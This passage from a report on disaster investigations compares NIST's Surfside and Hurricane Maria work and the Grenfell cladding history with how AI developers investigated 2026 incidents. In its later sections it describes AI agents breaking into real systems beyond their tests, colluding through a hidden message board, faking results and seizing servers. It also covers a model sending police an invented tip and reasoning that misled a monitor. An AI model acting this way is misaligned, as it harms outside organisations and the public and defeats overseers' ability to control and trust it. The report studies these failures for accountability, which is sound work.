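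The advisory committee has been kinder. In NCSTAC (2025), its annual report to Congress, it said the team had exhausted all the scenarios worth pursuing, and predicted that the final report would be "authoritative, professional, and unimpeachable". That is an odd prediction for an independent reviewer to make about an unfinished report. The committee's recommendations were more useful. It asked NIST to explain why the building stood for 40 years and to offer guidance on recognizing signs of distress. The second request is difficult to meet because gates jam and planters crack in many sound buildings. But the warnings at Surfside lasted three weeks, and an engineer who understood them could have had the building evacuated.

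The committee also noted that members of the public were frustrated by how long the investigation took and had expected it to assign responsibility. NIST could have prepared them better for the length of the investigation and for the fact that it would not assign responsibility. Leibowitz (2021) reported in the Miami Herald that the committee had already agreed that year to recommend that NIST explain its milestones more clearly, so that people would understand that answers come near the end.

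### Hurricane Maria has taken longer

Like the Surfside investigation, NIST's investigation of Hurricane Maria has taken years. The hurricane hit Puerto Rico in September 2017, and NIST established a team in February 2018. The team is studying the winds, the performance of hospitals, schools and shelters, the public's response to warnings, and how damage to buildings contributed to deaths. It was still reporting progress to the committee in September 2026, according to the agenda in NIST's *National Construction Safety Team Advisory Committee Meeting Fall 2026* (2026).

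| Disaster | NIST's final report | Time since the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| World Trade Center towers, September 2001 | October 2005 | 4 years |
| World Trade Center Building 7, September 2001 | November 2008 | 7 years |
| The Station, February 2003 | June 2005 | 2 years 4 months |
| Joplin, May 2011 | March 2014 | 2 years 10 months |
| Hurricane Maria, September 2017 | In progress, September 2026 | 9 years |
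| Champlain Towers South, June 2021 | In progress, September 2026 | 5 years 3 months |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Maria team. Maria damaged thousands of buildings across an island, and the pandemic began about two years into the work. NIST also runs three related projects on Puerto Rico's recovery under a separate windstorm program, and it extended its work to cover Hurricane Fiona, which struck in 2022. The wider scope will probably produce a richer report, but it gave the team more work. The team finished collecting data only in November 2024. The committee has asked for an account of the delays caused by the pandemic and by contracting problems, so federal purchasing seems to have slowed both investigations.

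The preliminary findings of NIST's Hurricane Maria investigation point toward standards for the faster winds that hills and mountains cause, better storm shelters, and backup power for hospital elevators and air-conditioning. Hospitals in Puerto Rico have gone through several more hurricane seasons without NIST's final recommendations. Some could have bought generators without them, but a designer accounting for the wind over a particular ridge needs NIST's data.

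Long investigations may also leave less capacity for new ones. In fiscal 2025, NIST scored 14 disasters to decide whether to send anyone, and made one visit, to the areas burned by the Los Angeles wildfires. It then decided against an investigation because of "resource constraints". NIST has not said that Surfside and Puerto Rico were the reason, but both investigations were drawing on the same small program. The advisory committee hoped that NIST would find the money to share what its staff had seen in Los Angeles.

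## Grenfell Tower and the Building Research Establishment

Just before 1 a.m. on June 14, 2017, a fire started in a kitchen in Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London. It spread through the building within a few hours and killed 72 people. The tower was concrete, but builders had refurbished it the year before and covered the outside with panels that had a polyethylene core between two thin sheets of aluminum. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found in 2019 that these panels were the principal reason the fire spread, and its *Phase 2 Report* restates the finding.

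Sixteen years before the disaster, the Building Research Establishment (BRE) had burned panels of this type in a test for the government. The flames rose 20 meters in five minutes. Neither BRE nor the government published the result, and in 2017 the official guidance still appeared to allow the panels on tall buildings.

After the Joplin tornado, it helped that NIST's investigators worked closely with the people who wrote the rules. BRE was even closer to them, yet the main lesson of the fires it investigated never properly reached the guidance. Moore-Bick, Akbor and Istephan (2024), who led the Grenfell inquiry, traced how this failure unfolded over a quarter of a century.

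### A laboratory close to the rules

BRE began investigating fires in the early 1970s, as a government laboratory. From 1988 the government paid it to find out whether the fire safety rules were working as intended, under a series of contracts called the Investigation of Real Fires project. The government privatized BRE in 1997 but kept renewing the contracts until 2017. Manufacturers also paid BRE to test their products, so a company whose product burned in a fire might be one of its customers.

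The Building Regulations for England and Wales require the outside walls of a building to resist the spread of fire "adequately". The housing ministry explains how to do this in a guide called Approved Document B. Builders can comply in other ways, but following the guide counts as evidence of compliance, and many in the industry treated it as the law. The ministry had to consult the public and an advisory committee before changing the guide, but unlike in the United States, it did not have to persuade a private code body or wait for 50 states to adopt the change. It also paid for BRE's investigations, so in principle a finding could become a rule much faster than in the United States.

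For tall buildings, the guide recommended that the outer surface of the walls have a rating called Class 0. A product qualified if it was made entirely of materials that hardly burn, or if it passed two small-scale laboratory tests meant mainly for indoor walls and ceilings. In one test, a technician heats the front of a sample 225 millimeters square and measures how much heat it gives off. In the other, the technician records how far flames travel across the surface of a larger sample in ten minutes.

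These tests show little about the material behind the surface. The aluminum face of a panel can shield a polyethylene core from the flame, so that the plastic melts and flows away instead of igniting. A panel filled with combustible plastic could therefore receive the highest rating for a wall lining.

### Knowsley Heights and Garnock Court

In April 1991 a fire at the foot of Knowsley Heights, an 11-story block near Liverpool, spread up the cladding to the roof, but nobody died. The panels were glass-reinforced plastic with a Class 0 rating, and the government had paid for them under a pilot scheme. Similar panels were being installed on other blocks, and within a week the ministry's press office asked colleagues to play down the fire.

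BRE, then still a government laboratory, drew attention to the lack of cavity barriers, which stop the gap behind the cladding from acting as a chimney. Its report missed the most important point, that the panels themselves could burn. Moore-Bick and colleagues think the investigators probably assumed that Class 0 meant non-combustible. The ministry acted quickly on BRE's findings, and in 1992 it strengthened its advice on cavity barriers and recommended Class 0 on both faces of the panels.

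In 1994, a BRE scientist, Raymond Connolly, burned ten full-size cladding systems, eight of them with Class 0 plastic sheeting, and the flames often reached the top of his nine-meter test rig. He concluded that small tests alone could not measure the danger. BRE published his report on the ministry's behalf, but Class 0 stayed in the guide. Connolly did not consider the matter urgent either. He expected BRE to develop a full-scale test and the ministry to make it a requirement.

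BRE had a full-scale cladding test by June 1999, when a fire at Garnock Court, a 14-story block in Scotland, killed one resident. A parliamentary committee then recommended that all cladding either be non-combustible or pass this test, and said the government should not wait for a fire with many deaths before acting. But the new edition of the guide, published in January 2000, offered the test only as an alternative to Class 0, so a manufacturer whose panels would fail the full-scale test could still rely on the small-scale ones. Officials told the minister that none of the committee's recommendations was substantial, and their written advice did not mention the committee's view that untested cladding should be non-combustible.

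Meanwhile, the local council had hired BRE to investigate Garnock Court. BRE told the council in a confidential report that the panels had almost certainly never met Class 0. Its later report to the ministry repeated an earlier one to the council almost word for word, but BRE left out any mention of Class 0, as well as its advice to the council to use non-combustible materials wherever possible.

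Moore-Bick and colleagues think someone probably removed the references to Class 0 deliberately, but they could not establish who or why. Brian Martin, one of the investigators, was splitting his time equally between BRE and the ministry, where he advised on Approved Document B. He said he knew nothing about the change and denied that either organization had ordered it. His double role should have made it easy for the finding to reach the ministry, but he said he had not discussed it with the official he reported to there.

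### The panel that passed

In 2001 BRE began another set of tests for the ministry, on products that an industry group had helped to choose. Manufacturers sold 11 of them as Class 0, but only four achieved that rating in the tests. Neither BRE nor the ministry told the manufacturers or the trading standards authorities about the failures.

One of the four was an aluminum panel with a polyethylene core. BRE also tested it at full scale, and it exceeded the temperature limit within three minutes. By five minutes the flames were about twice as high as the test rig, and staff put the fire out soon afterwards. The result was strong evidence that Class 0 was the wrong standard.

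BRE's report of September 2002 called the product an "aluminium sheet". It recorded that the panel had met Class 0 but was among the worst performers in other tests, and suggested that this might need further consideration. Two senior BRE scientists believed such panels were unsuitable for tall buildings but thought the ministry should decide what the results meant. The official who received the report seems to have thought that BRE was responsible for explaining the results.

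Moore-Bick and colleagues found no evidence of a cover-up. They think the ministry shelved the results and everyone then forgot them. In June 2017, two people who had worked on the project attended a government meeting about Grenfell Tower's cladding, and neither mentioned the test.

The ministry eventually tried to restrict combustible cores. In 2005 a fire in Salford took ten minutes to climb from a second-floor balcony to the top of a 19-story block, over aluminum panels filled with polystyrene. The ministry responded by adding the words "filler material" to a paragraph of the 2006 guide headed "Insulation Materials/Products". Officials later said they had meant this to cover the core of a panel, but few readers would have guessed it. They had added the words at the last minute, without consultation, and did not list them among the main changes. Martin first explained the meaning to people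 in the industry at a fairly small meeting in March 2016.

### Lakanal House

A fire at Lakanal House in south London killed six people on July 3, 2009. It spread both up and, unusually, down the building. BRE's investigators needed permission from the police and the London Fire Brigade to examine the site. Eleven days after the fire, before the investigators had tested the wall panels, Martin, now a full-time official, said he saw no need to change the guide. Two weeks later he told BRE that the ministry would not pay for any more visits.

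The ministry reasoned that the police and the fire brigade were already investigating, and Martin worried that a single fire might use up the budget. But the police and the brigade were mainly looking for breaches of the rules. BRE's job was to find out whether the rules were good enough, and nobody took over that work.

The police and the brigade then hired BRE to test the panels, which fell well short of Class 0 and dropped burning debris. One investigator told Martin about this by telephone, but nobody put it in writing. The head of the fire brigade asked the government to advise landlords across the country to check their panels. The ministry wrote to councils to remind them of the guidance but did not ask them to check anything.

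In March 2013 the coroner who had examined the deaths wrote to the Secretary of State, calling Approved Document B "a most difficult document to use". Among other things, she recommended a review to clarify its advice on fire spreading over outside walls. Officials told ministers that a confused expert witness had prompted her criticism. The Secretary of State replied within two months and promised a new edition in 2016 or 2017, but did not say whether he accepted her recommendations. The government was then trying to cut regulation under a policy called "one in, two out". The ministry had still not made the guide significantly clearer when builders finished work on Grenfell Tower in mid-2016.

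### Fifteen minutes per fire

The Investigation of Real Fires project had a budget of about £100,000 a year from 2006 to 2017. NIST spent more than 40 times as much on the Surfside investigation in fiscal 2025 alone. BRE typically reported on a few hundred fires a year, mostly from news stories, and had about 15 minutes for each. After a 2010 fire at Sudbury House, another London tower, BRE wrote a short summary from press reports. A video posted online on the day of the fire showed flames running up the outside of the building, whose panels later turned out to have polyethylene cores.

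BRE looked for patterns and did not let individual fires, however serious, affect its conclusions. This is a poor method for rare disasters, because one severe fire can be enough to show that a rule is inadequate. Every final research report from 2001 to 2015 contained the same sentence reaffirming that the regulations and the guide were effective overall. That sentence appeared even in the report covering the Salford fire, after which the ministry decided to amend the guide.

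The ministry weakened the project further in November 2012, when it told BRE not to offer policy recommendations unless asked. Moore-Bick and colleagues found no sign that the ministry ever asked for any. NIST's teams, by contrast, must publish their recommendations.

### What the Inquiry could do

The Grenfell Tower Inquiry could compel people to explain their decisions, which BRE had never been able to do, because the Inquiries Act 2005 allows the chairman to order people to testify and hand over documents. Under the Act, an inquiry cannot rule on civil or criminal liability, but it should not hold back because readers might infer liability from its findings. Moore-Bick's panel could therefore criticize people and organizations by name, which NIST's teams generally avoid.

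Witnesses still had reason to fear prosecution. Hearings on the causes of the fire began in January 2020 and stopped almost immediately at the request of some of the parties. They resumed about five weeks later, after the Attorney General undertook that witnesses' evidence would not be used against them in criminal proceedings. NIST cannot offer its witnesses comparable protection.

Even with this protection, the Inquiry could not recover what people had forgotten or never written down. Many witnesses said they could not remember events from 10 or 20 years earlier. The panel learned more from documents, such as a handwritten 1991 note about the press office's request and a 2009 email about stopping the visits to Lakanal House.

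The Inquiry's first report, in October 2019, covered the night of the fire. The second, on the causes, followed 312 days of hearings and filled seven volumes. Before publishing it, the Inquiry sent warning letters to 247 people and organizations it might criticize, and considering their replies took much longer than expected. The second report came out in September 2024, more than seven years after the fire. NIST took about as long to explain the collapse of World Trade Center Building 7.

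The government could act before the final report because the Inquiry published evidence as it went along. By the time the report came out, ministers had banned most combustible materials in the outside walls of buildings over 18 meters, and panels with ordinary polyethylene cores on buildings of any height.

Criminal cases have taken longer. Reuters' *UK police ask prosecutors to consider manslaughter charges over Grenfell fire* (2026) reports that police asked prosecutors to consider charges in September 2026. The police files cover 54 people and 20 companies and organizations, and Designing Buildings' *Grenfell investigation files passed to CPS* (2026) lists the housing ministry among them. Prosecutors expect to decide before the tenth anniversary of the fire, according to Hits Radio's *Grenfell fire investigators pass files on 20 firms and 54 people*. Prosecutors had priority after the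 Station nightclub fire, whereas in Britain the public got a full account first. The bereaved families have waited more than nine years to learn whether anyone will face trial.

### Conflict, secrecy and empty replies

The Inquiry concluded that BRE had "sacrificed rigorous application of principle to its commercial interests", as quoted by Inside Housing. BRE did not contest this in the reply quoted in johansen.se's *Grenfell inquiry*, an article by the historian Shane Ewen, and said only that it would review the report and keep working constructively with the government on the new testing regime. The Inquiry was equally critical of the ministry, which by 2016 knew about the dangers of combustible cladding and had failed to act.

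There is some evidence that commercial pressure affected BRE's advice. In 2003 it published a new edition of its cladding guide that left out an earlier warning that the Class 0 tests gave information only about surfaces. Moore-Bick and colleagues think commercial considerations probably played a part, although one of the guide's authors denied that they had wanted to avoid upsetting the industry.

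But privatization cannot explain everything, because BRE first misunderstood Class 0 while the government still owned it. Its most troublesome customer was arguably the ministry, which did not want to hear that its guide was inadequate. An investigator can take no money from manufacturers and still depend on an official who wrote the rule in question. NIST does not depend on manufacturers' test fees, but it works with the AI companies it might one day investigate.

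Secrecy probably did more damage. If BRE had published the 2001 test, fire brigades, insurers and architects could have avoided the panels without waiting for the ministry. Publication would not have guaranteed that they did, since Class 0 stayed in place even though Connolly's results were public. But the 2001 test would have been much harder to ignore, because a product that met the official standard had sent flames 20 meters up in five minutes.

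Nobody was required to answer BRE's reports. The parliamentary committee and the coroner received fairly quick replies, but these avoided the main point, so a simple duty to reply would have changed little. The Inquiry recommended a stronger duty, requiring the government to keep a public record of recommendations from inquiries, coroners and parliamentary committees. The record would include what the government had done about each recommendation and its reasons for rejecting any.

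### What the government had done by late 2026

The government accepted 49 of the final report's 58 recommendations in full and nine in principle, according to *The Government’s Annual Report 2026*, a summary by the law firm Edwin Coe. Three recommendations from the first report were also outstanding. According to the UK government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026), 30 of these 61 are complete and the government expects to finish the rest by the end of 2029. Construction is well behind, with nine of its 28 recommendations complete, partly because some of the changes need new laws.

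The Inquiry's main proposal was a single construction regulator, to replace a system that divided responsibility among many bodies. As a first step, the Building Safety Regulator became a separate public body in January 2026. The Inquiry also recommended that the single regulator test and certify products, but the UK government will not give it that role because doing so would create a conflict of interest. The government plans to strengthen oversight of the existing certifiers instead. Its objection is reasonable, since a regulator that had certified a dangerous panel might be slow to admit it. But the government's plan leaves testing with organizations that manufacturers pay, so much will depend on how strict the oversight is.

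Thouria Istephan, a member of the Inquiry's panel, has helped put its recommendations into practice. Edwin Coe's *The Government’s second progress report on the Grenfell Tower Inquiry* notes that she began a 12-month term as interim Chief Construction Adviser in September 2025. Her appointment kept the investigators' knowledge in use, as also happened after the Joplin tornado.

A consultation on further amendments to Approved Document B closed in July 2026 with more than 500 responses, which the regulator was analyzing in September. Repairing existing buildings is a much bigger job. At the end of July the ministry was monitoring 4,697 residential buildings over 11 meters tall with unsafe cladding, and builders had finished repairs on only 39 percent of them. The ministry believes there are more that it has not yet identified or brought into its programs. *Will the government's new remediation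 bill actually work?* (Apps, 2026) describes a bill to speed up the repairs, which was before a committee of MPs in November.

The UK government has also begun to record its responses in a public dashboard, *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 recommendations* (2025), which lists each recommendation, who is responsible for it and whether the government accepted it in full or only in principle. Anyone can now see which promises are overdue, which was hard to do after the coroner's letter of 2013. But the dashboard does not itself create a legal duty, and the government writes the entries about its own progress. A parliamentary committee is considering how Parliament could check these entries and should finish in early 2027.

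## How OpenAI and Anthropic investigated their own models in 2026

In the summer of 2026, the public learned that AI models being tested had got into the computer systems of real organizations. No accident investigator had powers like those of NIST or the Grenfell Inquiry over the developers. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic investigated their own models, decided which outsiders could see the evidence, and controlled most of the information that became public.

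The most serious cases happened during cybersecurity tests, in which a developer turns off some of a model's safeguards and asks it to break into a practice target. The models went beyond these targets and reached outside systems.

Developers normally keep a transcript of each run, whereas NIST's engineers had no comparable record at Surfside. The transcript includes the model's actions, their results and the reasoning the model wrote out between steps. But developers have far more transcripts than anyone can read, and records of several of these incidents were in Anthropic's files for months before anyone looked at them.

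### The warnings OpenAI missed

Between July 11 and July 13, OpenAI's agents compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

OpenAI connected its own incident to Hugging Face's on July 20, while following up an alert about its network. Its responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server. These matches between the two companies' records are strong evidence that they were investigating the same event. OpenAI told the public on July 21.

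In its technical report of August 26, OpenAI describes several earlier signs of trouble:

| Date | What OpenAI's staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw agents leaving each other messages on a shared server, and going online when they should not have | The significance did not reach the leaders responsible for incident response |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a cybersecurity test and the agents' message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
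| July 5 | After the server failed, responders found that agents had taken control of it | They took it offline, saved its storage and blocked the routes they knew about |
| July 7 | | Cybersecurity tests resumed, and agents reached the public internet the next day |

OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. The June 27 responders had found the message board, but the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about it on July 6. Much the same happened with BRE's 2001 cladding test.

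An investigator would most want to understand the decision of June 27, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, complains that OpenAI's report contains none of its employees' reasoning and almost none of the models' own words. The on-call staff may have had good reasons for their advice, but without knowing those reasons, other developers can't tell whether to change their own alerts, training or rules about who may stop a test.

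OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate is encouraging, but OpenAI made it already knowing what to look for.

### Six days on OpenAI's premises

OpenAI invited two outside research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) presents their findings and was published on the same day as OpenAI's report. At 91 pages, it was more than twice as long, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

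The review was originally meant to last two days. OpenAI first gave the reviewers about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the reviewers pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a much fuller set. In the end, they had six days on site, about 1,300 transcripts, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI.

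They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through the message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended.

The two reports differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI says the models were trying to find or steal the solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they wrongly expected it to check how they had obtained the answers. The difference affects what a developer should do next, because keeping solutions off the internet would remove the first motive but not the second. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so neither document resolves the disagreement.

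OpenAI limited the review to the period from June 26 to July 13 and to seven agreed questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The reviewers could not examine how the behavior arose in training, whether the safeguards were adequate, or how OpenAI had handled its own investigation. OpenAI candidly reported that cheating had increased during the training runs behind its main model and that training had sometimes rewarded it, but the reviewers had no opportunity to check this. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike, as an expert assisting its lawyers, to validate key findings.

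The reviewers could not run the main model, an internal research system that OpenAI had never planned to release. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and said its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just attacked another company, but it ruled out running the model again, at least for the time being.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published review. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The reviewers stated that, apart from the removals they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

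The reviewers could not read all 1,300 very long transcripts in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. The reviewers noticed no lies in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have detected any.

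The agents had also tampered with some of the records. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained faked results, all of them apparently small experiments. By July 19 agents had gained control of the system that held the message board, and OpenAI did not copy the board until July 20. The reviewers thought it unlikely that agents had altered the board significantly, but they could not rule it out. NIST has had to deal with lost steel and missing drawings in its investigations, but not with evidence altered by the thing it was investigating.

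Wijk and colleagues also said they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, although they stood by their conclusions. Any reviewer who needs an invitation will face the same pressure.

### What Anthropic found when it looked

Anthropic began searching its own records on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It looked through about 141,000 test runs and on July 30 disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems.

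Anthropic's staff found a fourth incident in August, while gathering transcripts for a review by METR. It dated from January and was in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. The review thus led to a finding before METR had examined anything, because Anthropic had to assemble the evidence for someone else.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated filter picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Few outside bodies could have searched on this scale, but the result depends on how well one Claude model can recognize another's misconduct.

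Less severe cases were still coming to light. On the night of July 18, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had sent Philadelphia's police an invented tip about an unsolved killing. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that the model's task was to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited destructive actions but not submitting forms. The model wrote that it had seen someone matching the description, although the page gave none.

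Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Until then, the police had not known about it either. Their system had marked it as spam, and nobody had passed it on for investigation. Anthropic disclosed it on October 9 along with other unintended actions, including the visa forms. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

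| Event in 2026 | How the developer found out | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| January: early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | Gathering transcripts for METR, August | About 7 months |
| April: earliest of the three incidents disclosed on July 30 | Search that followed OpenAI's announcement | About 3 months |
| July 11: OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Alert on OpenAI's network, then a match with Hugging Face's evidence | 9 days |
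| July 18: Claude Haiku 4.5 sends a false police tip | Anthropic's test logs, September 28 | About 10 weeks |

Hugging Face could detect a break-in by itself, but a police officer reading a plausible tip cannot tell that a model wrote it. In cases like the tip, the developer may be the only one who can discover the incident.

In response, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. It considers the October cases much less severe than the break-ins, which seems fair.

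In one other case, an outside body already held the evidence. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on August 4 that Claude Mythos 5 had acted beyond the scope of its test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. The institute had run the test, so it did not need to ask Anthropic for the transcripts. But it was also partly investigating its own decisions, because it had deliberately left the internet connected, as was its normal practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out in October alongside a separate report by the institute.

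### Anthropic changes its explanation

Anthropic's first account of the three break-ins, on July 30, was fairly reassuring. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a mistake in setting up the test environment had left them connected. Anthropic said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models.

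The evidence about the models' beliefs came mainly from their written reasoning, in which they regularly called the internet a simulation. By September 9, Anthropic had decided that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. It attributed the mistake to wanting to disclose the incidents quickly.

The new explanation had two parts. Anthropic called the first "biased reasoning", meaning that the models interpreted evidence selectively in ways that justified what they were doing. The second was "recklessness", a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

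The most worrying case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package on a public repository and later got into a security company's database. Anthropic's researchers tested the July explanation in several ways:

- They showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run on its own. The copies judged 79 percent of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly recognized such signs only three times.
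- They paused the transcript at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. It often said yes around the time it chose its plan, and much less often later.
- They presented the same kind of question as a private note that the operators would not read. The model was then about twice as likely to acknowledge possible harm.
- They ran the model again from points shortly before important decisions, after editing the evidence to make the internet look more real or more obviously fake. This changed what the model wrote about its surroundings but had no clear effect on what it did.

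The last result is the strongest evidence against the July explanation. If the model had attacked only because it thought the internet was fake, signs that it was real should have made an attack less likely. The supposed belief in a simulation still mattered, though. When the researchers added a line explicitly stating that the system was live on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route, although it sometimes looked for a simulated one. It seems to have kept going as long as the evidence left any doubt that the system was real.

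The other two cases that Anthropic studied in depth were different. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target. The model went ahead much less often when given added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. Clearer instructions might therefore have prevented that incident, but they seem a less reliable fix for Mythos 5, which often stopped following a reminder of the task's limits after a few more steps.

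The third, an internal research model, stopped its attack as soon as it realized that the internet was real, but in most of the repeated runs it carried on. An investigator with only the original transcript would have formed too favorable a view of the model.

These experiments have limits. The repeated runs began partway through a transcript, so misconduct earlier in the transcript may have encouraged more. AI graders classified most of the answers. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 knew it was being misleading, and could not identify a single cause in the model's training.

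The operational failure was also real. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the tests had been properly isolated from the internet. A failure can have more than one cause, as at Champlain Towers South. But an inquiry that ended in July would mainly have recommended better isolation for tests, which does little for customers who use Claude with the internet connected. (Anthropic thinks this behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where additional safeguards apply.)

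When Anthropic tested its new monitoring on the old transcripts, the model's written reasoning also misled one type of automated monitor, which missed the Mythos 5 incident because it classified everything as simulated. Investigators would do better to check such reasoning against other evidence than to treat it as an objective record of events.

Anthropic published the full Mythos 5 transcript so that others could build on its analysis. Outside engineers never got comparable material for World Trade Center Building 7. Anthropic also gave METR broader terms than OpenAI did. The agreement covered all four incidents and could be extended beyond the initial eight weeks. METR could see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees could share confidential information with it.

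### Letters from Congress

Members of Congress could ask questions, but a letter does not compel an answer. Representative Greg Casar led a group that wrote to Anthropic on August 10, and the company replied two weeks later. In a second letter, on September 2, Casar (2026) called the reply "insufficient" and said that Anthropic had withheld the logs and not fully answered most of the questions. Among those still open were:

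- how often in the past year a model deployed inside Anthropic had acted outside its authorized environment, and whether the company had told anyone;
- which of Anthropic's internal systems a compromised model could reach;
- whether anyone had warned the company of such an incident;
- when staff must report an incident to the company's leaders, the affected parties and the government.

Anthropic's report of September 9 answered some of the other questions in the letter. It described the models' instructions, gave the results of the experiments and revealed that there had been other incidents besides the three. It explained that Mythos 5 had looked for money to pay for a phone number. The letter may not have prompted any of this, since Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had announced on August 31 that a deeper analysis was under way.

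Casar also asked whether anyone had kept network logs of the test environments, and who was responsible for reading them. A network log is a separate record of the traffic that left the test environment, so an investigator could use it to check a transcript.

The same letter names Irregular, an outside testing company, in connection with Anthropic's tests. OpenAI separately reported that a faulty setup at Irregular had given OpenAI's models internet access during tests. Each developer could explain what its own models had done, but an investigator with authority over all three companies could have examined Irregular's systems directly and checked whether the same mistake caused both sets of incidents.

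NIST is not among the outside investigators that either company named. Its clearest contribution came afterwards, in the October guidance on control incidents.

### Should developers investigate themselves?

The companies can make a good case for investigating their own models. Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents a week after it began looking, and OpenAI published a technical report about five weeks after linking its agents to Hugging Face. NIST's fastest investigation under the 2002 Act took more than two years. The developers had to contain the damage in any case, and they knew what their own logs meant. Even METR's reviewers needed OpenAI's staff to explain how the datasets were put together.

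Both companies also published things that embarrassed them. OpenAI described the warnings it had missed, and Anthropic withdrew its own explanation within six weeks. Quintiere waited far longer than that for NIST to answer his criticisms of its World Trade Center report.

Critics reply that a company can be candid in what it publishes and still choose what outsiders may check. Casar pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic could evaluate its claim that its normal safeguards would have prevented the incidents. The letter also noted that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught them. Anthropic has since partly answered the first point by testing its safeguards against the old transcripts and publishing the results. The second is harder to answer because Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI's announcement.

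METR wants more access than OpenAI gave it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, a thorough inquiry would require running every model involved, seeing complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data. At OpenAI, METR's reviewers got most of the relevant transcripts and some of the interviews. A commenter on the LessWrong version of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, blamed OpenAI for its restrictive terms and called for access and editorial independence comparable to the NTSB's, by law if necessary.

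The critics are most persuasive about decisions by the companies' employees. A developer will want to run more tests, so it has a strong reason to find out how its agents got past a barrier, but less reason to publish a full account of why its staff let a suspicious test continue. OpenAI excluded its own response from METR's review, so the reviewers could not investigate the June 27 decision.

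## Establishing the cause of an AI incident

Anthropic could correct its first explanation of the break-ins because it had kept the transcripts and could still run the models. An outside investigator would need the transcripts and a way to run the models, plus an account of what the company's staff knew and decided. The investigator's job is then to preserve the evidence, work out the order of events, list the possible causes and test as many of them as they can.

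The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published an unusually detailed investigation of its own July 2026 incident. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28 during a cybersecurity exercise that AISI had run 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, an agent had acted against real people or organizations. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 sent malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tried to establish why the model did this.

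### Evidence and how it disappears

Many of the records of an AI incident will disappear unless someone acts quickly.

| Evidence | What an investigator can learn from it | How it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs: timed inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it | The order of events, and which component failed | The company deletes them on a schedule, or never stored them |
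| Prompts and the model's intermediate reasoning | What the operator asked for, and how the model described its choices | The company keeps only a summary of the reasoning |
| Tool and network records | What the agent did to other systems | Other companies hold them, or web pages change |
| Exact model version | Whether the same model would do it again | The developer updates or retires the model |
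| System configuration: settings, permissions, connecting software | Whether the setup made the failure possible | Engineers fix the fault and overwrite the old setup |
| Training records | Where a tendency came from | The developer discards old data and versions, or treats them as trade secrets |
| Staff decisions | Who knew of the risk, and what they did about it | Nobody wrote them down, or people forget |

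Companies delete logs to save money and to protect customers' privacy. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to store no data from some approved customers.

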